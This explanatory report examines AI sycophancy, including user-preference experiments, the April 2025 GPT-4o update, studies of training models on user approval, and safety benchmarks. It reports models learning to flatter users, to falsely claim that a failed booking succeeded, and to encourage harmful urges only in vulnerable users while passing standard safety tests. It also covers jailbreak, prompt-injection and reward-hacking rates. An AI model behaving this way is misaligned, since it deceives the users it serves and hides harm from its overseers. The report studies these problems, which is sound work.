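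Next, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who doesn't choose the chatbot.

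Participants called the sycophantic version objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Many seem to have mistaken flattery for an impartial opinion, so better information might have changed their minds. But each person used only one version, and the critical one was instructed to find fault, so the experiment may show only that people dislike a chatbot that condemns them.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026), 500 people described a personal situation and had three exchanges with each of three unlabelled chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with them, another stayed neutral and the third questioned their views. Afterwards, 54.6% said they most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random.

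Users who chose the more flattering model tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than other users to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many people apparently wanted something other than the best advice, so telling them which chatbot advises better might not change their choice.

The neutral chatbot was colder than most products, though, because a second AI pass removed validating language from its answers. Participants' choices also reflect only a first impression, formed over three exchanges. And 45% of participants chose one of the other two chatbots, which would be a large market for a developer willing to sell a franker chatbot.

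Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had up to twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood as the weeks passed, and became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Drop-out rates were similar across the chatbot groups, but the researchers paid a bonus for finishing, so the rates are poor evidence of which chatbot people would have kept using unpaid.

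### Decisions with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, what a company would earn, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. Some chatbots were ordinary, and others had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

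The ordinary chatbot flattered people, and 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning, yet it moved their choices the other way. Without a chatbot, people who leaned high and people who leaned low made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with each group moving roughly 0.1 towards the other. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the gap would widen.

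Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped by raising points that people had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the points supported the user's leaning, and the extra flattery cancelled most of the narrowing, leaving the gap about as wide as it was without a chatbot.

Participants didn't enjoy the extra flattery either, rating the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could plausibly be due to chance. All these differences are tiny. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, so a developer had more to gain from a better model than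 from adjusting the flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. But sycophancy rose only slightly among models released since 2024, and the rise could be due to chance. At that pace, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the deliberately sycophantic version. If users were rewarding ever more flattery, sycophancy would probably have risen faster. However, the comparison covers only first replies to questions about these 30 decisions, so it could miss a large increase in flattery on other subjects, such as people's marriages.

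### A preferred level of flattery

The experiments seem to conflict partly because they compared flattering chatbots with very different alternatives.

| Study | Subject | Alternative to the more flattering chatbot | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Users' own conflicts | One with instructions to find fault | The more flattering one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | One neutral and one challenging | The more flattering one (54.6%) |
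| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decision tasks | An ordinary one, which already flatters | The ordinary one, barely |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy debates | An ordinary one, which already flatters | No clear difference |

One possible explanation for all four results is that people like validation up to roughly the level that ordinary models provide, and gain little from more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to this level.

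Naveed and Fain provide the best check, because they tested four levels of sycophancy. They had 200 people debate policies such as a four-day working week with versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version, instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the ordinary version. It also scored lower on respect and trust. The two versions that were more sycophantic than the ordinary one did no better than it, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences.

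If users prefer a certain level of flattery, competition won't make chatbots ever more flattering, but it will hurt a developer that makes its own chatbot much less flattering. That is a problem because the ordinary level is already high. Naveed and Fain ran separate tests in which repeated challenges pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The ordinary version's final answer was right on 60% of questions, compared with 82% for the objective version. A developer that switched to the objective version might have a more reliable product but less satisfied users.

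A company might avoid the penalty for an objective chatbot by changing how the chatbot disagrees. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, so users may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its willingness to disagree. Tone and agreement can have different effects. In an experiment by Sun and Wang, which Conlon and Schwardmann cite, agreement raised trust when it came without flattery.

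The subject of the conversation may matter as well. Many of the decision tasks paid people for choosing well, which gave them a reason to value useful advice. In a quarrel, people may never find out whether the chatbot judged it correctly, so they can easily mistake pleasant advice for good advice. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot's effect on choices did not differ significantly between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. But deciding how much to give a stranger is very different from deciding whether to apologise to one's wife, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more damage where people's identity or ego is involved.

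### Warning labels

If people prefer flattery only because they mistake it for honest advice, a warning should help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (June 2026), an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

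The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to use it again. The larger of the two effects on intention was 0.15 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the label would be less keen to return than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 54% of the time.

None of the labels measurably changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. People also felt just as understood as before, which may be why the flattery still influenced them. This is discouraging for lawmakers considering such labels, since users who have read the warning seem about as easy to influence as those who haven't.

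The result is a little more encouraging for the view that better information can redirect competition, because the warnings weakened demand for flattery. The warnings applied to the only chatbot on offer, so nobody could respond by switching. A published score comparing several chatbots might have a larger effect, if some scored clearly better than others.

### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and thousands of users protested. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they described GPT-4o as a companion and its successors as "cold" and "robotic". OpenAI restored the model within days, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o again in February 2026, users planned demonstrations at its San Francisco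 headquarters (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Others built their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026).

The protesters had several grievances, so the protest does not prove that people want flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts that used the #Keep4o hashtag in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work. Users also objected to losing a choice they had paid for. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, and people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to post under a hashtag demanding its return.

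Vocal users on Reddit were divided over flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, found by searching Reddit's main ChatGPT forum for words related to sycophancy. Many users complained about flattery, as users had in April 2025, and some wrote instructions to suppress it. Others, often isolated or in distress, sought it out. This sample is skewed too, because a search for words like "flattery" mostly finds people who have noticed it.

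OpenAI (2026) said in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The share was higher among users who could choose it, because most users did not pay and so did not have the option. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. OpenAI was defending its decision to retire the model, so it had a reason to quote the smaller figure.

By then, some people who missed GPT-4o's manner could get something like it from newer models. OpenAI said the feedback had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A small group of paying customers had changed a product with hundreds of millions of users. Such settings make the average user's preference less important, because lonely or distressed users can ask for more validation than most people want, and they may be the ones validation harms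 most.

### A test that lasts months

The longest of these experiments ran for three weeks, and most of the conversations lasted only minutes. Over a year, users might tire of flattery, stop trusting it after a bad decision, or come to depend on it. Companies would care about even small differences in how many users stay each month. If 95% stay each month, 54% remain after a year, but if 94% stay, 48% do. An experiment with 500 people would probably miss a one-point difference in a single month, but a developer could detect it with about 8,000 users in each group.

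The missing test is a year-long trial in which a developer would randomly give consenting adults one of four chatbots. Two would agree with users as readily as today's models do, and two would agree less readily. Each pair would have one version with a warm tone and one with a plain tone. No version would flatter people more than they are used to. The developer would record who stayed, who paid and who left for a rival. Months later, it would ask users how the chatbot's advice had turned out, including whether they had made up after their quarrels.

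If the warm but less agreeable version kept as many users as the ordinary one, developers could reduce sycophancy without losing customers. If it lost users even though its advice turned out better, developers would need a reason other than sales to reduce sycophancy.

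## What happens when models are trained to win approval

A developer can produce a flattering chatbot without meaning to, because users' approval also goes into training. Late in training, the developer has the model answer many requests and scores each answer with reward signals, which are numbers representing qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The developer then adjusts the model so that it gives more of the kinds of answer that score highly. If people tend to click thumbs-up when a chatbot praises them, and those clicks count towards the score, the model will learn to praise people more. Something like this happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week.

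### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to April 29. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it gave more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined changes involving fresher data, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked useful when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As in the earlier example with approval and correctness, changing the weight given to each signal changed which answers scored best. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the clicks.

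Before the release, the update did well on automated tests of skills and behaviour, and in an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model and judge its manner, said this one "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good test results and released it. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although it had already written in its published rules for the model that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune reported.

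The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the updated model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The test users liked a model that the public then complained about. One possible reason is that a user who is told his business idea is brilliant has little cause for suspicion until he sees that ChatGPT gives everyone else the same praise. An A/B test records each user's reaction separately, so it can miss a fault that people notice only when they compare the responses they got.

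OpenAI also changed its launch rules. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and it had used tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch.

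### Return visits as a target

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He said this was controversial because the company had previously cared more about whether its demonstrations impressed people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

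Four unnamed employees said that the version OpenAI released in April, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. In its own account, OpenAI says that users liked the update but gives no figures for return visits. If the employees are right, tracking return visits instead of thumbs-up clicks would not have caught the problem, because flattery raised both.

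The rollback didn't remove all the flattery either. It restored a version from March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman publicly called too sycophantic. According to the investigation, OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that it was better at detecting mental health problems but could miss harmful patterns over a long conversation. Four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages said that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. He told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

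This is some of the most direct evidence for the view that competition weakens safety, although it relies on the employees' account of messages that outsiders can't check. Managers who miss a target for daily users have a reason to question whatever made the chatbot less appealing, though they could also bring people back without flattery, by making its answers faster or more accurate.

The pressure continued in December, when *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Altman had called a "code red" over competition from Google and wanted to pause side projects for eight weeks. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* says the Wall Street Journal found that he also wanted "better use of user signals". A blog post by ziyunli quotes the Journal's explanation that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day,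 and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they picked. Test versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little at science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the choices because GPT-4o was so popular, despite warnings from some staff that overuse could make the model unsafe. This account comes from unnamed people, and the blog repeats it second-hand.

OpenAI describes its goals more gently in public. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also says the company looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. In December, Turley said the aim was to keep growing while making ChatGPT "feel even more intuitive and personal", according to Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025).

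OpenAI already had some reason to doubt that frequent use means people are better off. It and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes.

### Moloch's Bargain

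Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from its update what training on approval does by itself. El and Zou (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title alludes to an essay about competition that leaves everybody worse off. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are small models by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each. The procedure had four steps.

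1. The model reads a product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article. It writes two versions of a sales pitch, campaign speech or social media post, under instructions to stay faithful to the source.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character comments on the two versions and picks one.
3. The researchers train the model on the version that most characters picked, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. In a second method, they also train it to predict the characters' comments.
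4. The trained model writes about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The characters compare its messages with those of the untrained model, and GPT-4o checks both sets for problems.

The table shows how many messages GPT-4o flagged. In the "after" columns, the first figure is for training on the preferred messages alone and the second is for the method that added comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
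|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% / 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% / 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% | 30.01% / 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% / 24.97% |
| Unsupported figures in speeches | 5.70% | 6.97% / 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% / 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.69% / 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% / 1.37% |
| Unsupported figures in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% |

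El and Zou call the unsupported figures disinformation, but the check flagged any number missing from the source, so a true figure that the model had learned in training would also count. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78 deaths.

Social media produced both the most striking result and the clearest exception. After training with comments, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's posts, and the number with unsupported figures rose from 17 in 1,024 (1.66%) to 49 (4.79%). Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of comparisons, but the share with unsupported figures fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Both models ended up near 5%, so training for the same audience may have made their writing styles more alike.

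The sales results are much weaker. When trained on preferred pitches alone, Llama won 56.3% of comparisons, while its misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.41%, roughly one more in 1,024. When comments were added to the training, it won 55.9%, and misleading pitches rose by about three. Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 15 under the first method, but it won hardly any more often than before, so the increase can't have been a trade-off for higher sales. Differences this small could be due to chance.

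The speeches give the most consistent support, since populist language and unsupported figures rose for both models under both methods. For example, Llama trained with comments won 54.9% of the time, and the share of its speeches with unsupported figures rose from 5.08% to 6.41%. The importance of the populist language is more debatable, because GPT-4o checked for phrases such as "fight for the people", which honest candidates also use.

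El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misleading pitches again increased on average, but unsupported figures in speeches showed no average change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The harm therefore depends partly on the audience, so a model trained for one group of users may behave differently from the same model trained for another.

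In a check of one result with real people, 38 participants made 925 choices between product descriptions by the untrained Llama and by Llama trained with comments. They chose the trained model's text 520 times (56.2%), very close to the simulated figure of 55.9%, which makes the simulated audience more believable, at least for sales pitches. However, the participants couldn't buy the products, so none of them could discover that a promised feature was missing and leave a bad review.

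The check also doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches. Only 2.6% of Llama's pitches were misleading after training with comments. Even if those had won every comparison instead of half, they would have added 1.3 percentage points to its win rate, out of a gain of 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of exaggeration, most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. Encouragingly, this suggests a seller could remove the misleading pitches and keep most of the extra sales.

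### Users who reward bad advice

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds, with other models playing the users.

In one setting, a customer asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the customer seeing the error. Customers gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often told customers the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

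Another setting resembled therapy. Users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement this way, the chatbot learned to identify them from information about their characters. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not change.

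Averages can hide such a problem when it affects few users. Suppose a model gives harmful advice to only 2% of its users, in 90% of their conversations. An inspector who reads 100 conversations, each with a random user, has a 16% chance of seeing nothing wrong. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the model gave harmful advice at the same rate but only to a group of that size, an inspector who read 1,000 conversations would still miss it 53% of the time. An A/B test that compares average satisfaction is no better, because the other 99.93% of users determine almost all of the average.

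Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows that this kind of targeting is possible but not how common it would be. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also behaved worse after training, so using a larger model didn't prevent the problem. Williams and colleagues also cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings could lead models to mislead the raters about facts and computer code.

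El and Zou's looser replication, which used a different training method and an audience that had not been instructed to reward harm, found smaller and less consistent effects. Chatbots in public use have also changed less than these experiments might suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann found only a slight rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024. Developers use many reward signals besides approval, which probably limit sycophancy. More capable models could be better at identifying gullible users, but also at following rules against exploiting them.

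### Fixes and how well they work

One remedy is to ask users to rate the chatbot later. A traveller who discovers at the airport that he has no ticket will not rate it highly. After the April update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and in August 2025 it was still improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

Collecting ratings later helps only if the user learns something in the meantime. A man who asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother may be just as pleased with bad advice a year later. If the employees' account is correct, HH did well on users' daily returns as well as their immediate preferences. Training on later ratings might also reward deceptions that last longer. Williams and colleagues consider this likely as training methods improve. When they trained over conversations of up to ten exchanges, they saw no significant increase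 in harm compared with shorter ones, but the training was too unstable to settle the question.

Another remedy is an accuracy constraint, under which the developer discards any answer that fails a check, however much users liked it. This is stricter than giving accuracy more weight, because approval can't make up for a failure. The developer has to enforce the constraint, since telling a model to be accurate is not enough. El and Zou's models were told to stay faithful to their sources and still added figures that weren't in them.

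Williams and colleagues tested two ways of enforcing good behaviour. In the first, they mixed safe answers into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the therapy chatbot gave nearly as much harmful advice as before. But it scored better on the standard safety tests, so a developer that relied on those tests would have thought the method had worked.

In the second, they had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then steered customers away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy setting, the filter caught the most blatant cases, but the model still learned from the remaining borderline ones to encourage harmful behaviour.

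A filter can fail in this way because it removes the worst answers without changing which of the remaining answers users prefer. Suppose it rejects everything above 5 on a ten-point scale of harm. If users prefer answers at 5 to answers at 3, training will still push the model towards 5, and the model may then go past 5 in unfiltered conversations. A developer could reduce this pressure by also penalising milder harm. When Williams and colleagues trained the model to avoid the rejected answers instead of deleting them, the results improved in some settings, but no version of the filter was clearly best.

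Constraints should work better when the checker can compare the answer with something definite. A simple program could check every number in a social media post against the news article, and it would have caught the altered death toll. Advice about a family quarrel is harder to check in this way.

The last remedy is to let someone veto a release. The best evidence for it is the April update itself, because OpenAI would have avoided the episode if it had acted on its testers' unease. But one correct warning doesn't show how often testers would object to a harmless model, and each false alarm would delay the company while its rivals kept working. GPT-5 did better with distressed users after OpenAI made its launch rules stricter, but it was also a new model, so the rules may explain little of the improvement.

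OpenAI has refused some business outright. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches through OpenAI's paid service, the company rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the same kind of training for sales pitches and social media posts. OpenAI loses a few customers by banning election content, but it could lose millions of daily users by blocking a popular version of ChatGPT. Its launch rules leave that decision to the company, and within months of adopting them, its managers were trying to raise daily use by 5%.

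## Whether safety can be measured well enough to compete on

Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI measured how much users liked the new model but not how much it flattered them, and the company relied on the measurements it had. Customers who want a safer system have a similar problem. They can look up prices and capability scores in minutes, but few ever see a safety figure they could check. Such figures may matter more than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the top models are now so close in capability that competition is moving towards cost, reliability and usefulness.

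### Counting failures

Verified reliability is the easiest kind of safety to quantify, and anyone with the same tasks and the same version of the system can repeat the count of failures. However, measuring it takes a large number of tasks.

Suppose a system fails once in every 1,000 tasks on average. Its chance of completing 3,000 tasks in a row without failing is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tasks can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level is 3 divided by the number of failure-free tasks.

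| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free tasks needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million |
| Below one in a billion | About 3 billion |

A single failure raises the number of tasks required from 2,995 to about 4,740. Even good systems will often fail at least once during the test. A system that fails on only 0.05% of tasks, half the claimed rate, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure.

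Buyers also want to know which of two systems is better. A tester would have to run each model on nearly 4,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% one. Running that many costs far more if each task is a day of programming than if it is reading an invoice. No laboratory could run enough tests for the one-in-a-billion accident described earlier.

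The calculation also assumes that the tasks resemble the buyer's own and are independent of each other. A tool that reads 3,000 typed invoices perfectly may still fail on every handwritten one, and 3,000 tasks made by rewording 100 originals provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent ones.

### Robustness under attack

The best-known public test of how chatbots handle dangerous requests is AILuminate, run by MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and other groups. Its testers send a chatbot single messages of the kind a malicious or vulnerable person might write. The messages cover 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and unqualified medical advice. Specialised AI models judge whether each answer breaks the rules. Developers can practise on 12,000 public prompts, but the official test uses another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps private.

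The share of a system's answers that break the rules determines its grade, from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires a share below 0.1%, and the other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference built from two small, freely downloadable models. With 12,000 prompts, up to six bad answers would still support the 0.1% claim at 95% confidence. But if the prompts were spread evenly over the 12 categories, each category would have 1,000, and even no bad answers in one category would only support a claim that the share there is below 0.3%.

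No system has earned Excellent on MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which lists 15 systems by name, all built on models from 2024. Four received Very Good, including two Claude models, and eight received Good, including GPT-4o. Two Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when the testers added a filter that screens answers. A grade therefore applies only to the set-up tested, and a customer who turns off the filter is using a lower-graded system.

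MLCommons has also tested 39 systems against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. In its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the systems received a lower grade under attack than in ordinary use, and six of those fell by two grades. None was graded above Good. MLCommons withheld the systems' names because the test is still in development, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them.

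The grades are also so broad that a developer can improve a lot without getting a better one. On the scale that MLCommons published with its jailbreak results, Very Good covers rates of bad answers from 0.1% to 7.7%. A developer that cut its rate from 7% to 1% would keep the same grade, while a rival that went from 8% to 7.6% would move up one, so customers who looked only at grades would reward the smaller improvement.

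FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, uses a finer scale. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or computer security. It ran the same attacks on four leading models. Two could be jailbroken to this degree for under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for the other two, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It warns that a skilled attacker could do better, and that a good result does not certify a model as safe.

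A price gap that wide is easy to understand and unlikely to be due to luck. But these safeguards mostly protect people other than the customers, who have shown little willingness to pay for that. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its minimum standard in public contracts, which would create demand that private buyers don't.

Gray Swan, a testing startup, publishes results on 17 measures. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch article, gives some of them. One measure is reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best on this measure,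 with attacks succeeding 2.3% to 2.5% of the time.

Leading providers had similar reliability in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, but Gray Swan's figures suggest that the differences are now very large on some measures. A single safety ranking can mislead, because the best developer in those figures depends on whether the buyer worries more about faked work or hijacked agents.

### Interpretability has no comparable score

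Buyers can find much less information about how interpretable a model is. AILuminate has no category for interpretability, and none of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's safety index covers it. To measure it, a tester could hide a known fault in a model, give investigators the available tools, and count how often they find the fault within a day. Outsiders could repeat this with a model that anyone can download, but for a closed model they would need the developer's permission. The score would depend on the investigators' skill and tools as well as on the model.

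A plausible explanation of a model's decision can also be wrong. A bank gains nothing by showing its regulator a neat account of why the model refused a loan if the real reason was the applicant's postcode. Some experts doubt how much safety interpretability would provide even if the explanations were right. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) objected that "detection is not prevention". That objection seems a little too strong for loans, since a loan officer can overrule a decision once she sees the reason for it, but it is fair for an agent that acts faster than anyone can read its explanations.

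### Grading the company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers rather than models. It aims to put pressure on their reputations by making their safety practices visible and comparable. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts read evidence on nine companies and graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The experts chose their own weights within each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

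| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The index scores how models behave only in its current-harms column, using four sets of outside benchmarks. The column also covers matters such as privacy and military use. On that column alone, Meta would drop from fourth place to joint sixth, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the overall scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs. They are more useful to a customer judging whether a supplier is likely to handle the next problem responsibly.

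Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, through their publications and a survey. The four companies that didn't answer the survey took the bottom four places. Careless companies may be less likely to answer, but not answering also lowers a company's score directly, because the Future of Life Institute counts engagement with its survey as one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, which measures its agreement with a policy position more than its conduct. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, said the framework didn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

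Customers don't appear to have acted on the grades. In July, xAI (now SpaceXAI) fell from a D to an F and OpenAI from a C+ to a C. Yet the share of Ramp's businesses that were customers of each company was higher in October than in July. Prices changed and new products came out over the same period, which might have hidden a small effect from the grades, but the businesses that signed up with xAI probably didn't give its F much weight.

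MLCommons aims its work more directly at purchasers. In 2025 its executive director, Rebecca Weiss, said companies had "no common, trusted means of comparing model risk" (TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*). In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a plan for a simple risk label to help companies choose suppliers, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It invited buyers to start consulting its grades but named none that had used them to choose a model. Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have people in the group that works on the tests. These developers know a lot about how models fail, and they also have an interest in where the grade boundaries are set.

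### How the scoring rule picks the winner

Two honest testers can rank the same models differently depending on how they score cheating. Suppose model A solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 30 and fails 20, while model B solves 60 and never cheats. If cheating counts as failure, B wins by 60% to 50%. If it counts as success, A wins by 80% to 60%. If the tester excludes the tasks where A cheated, A scores 50 out of 70, or 71%, which also beats B's 60%.

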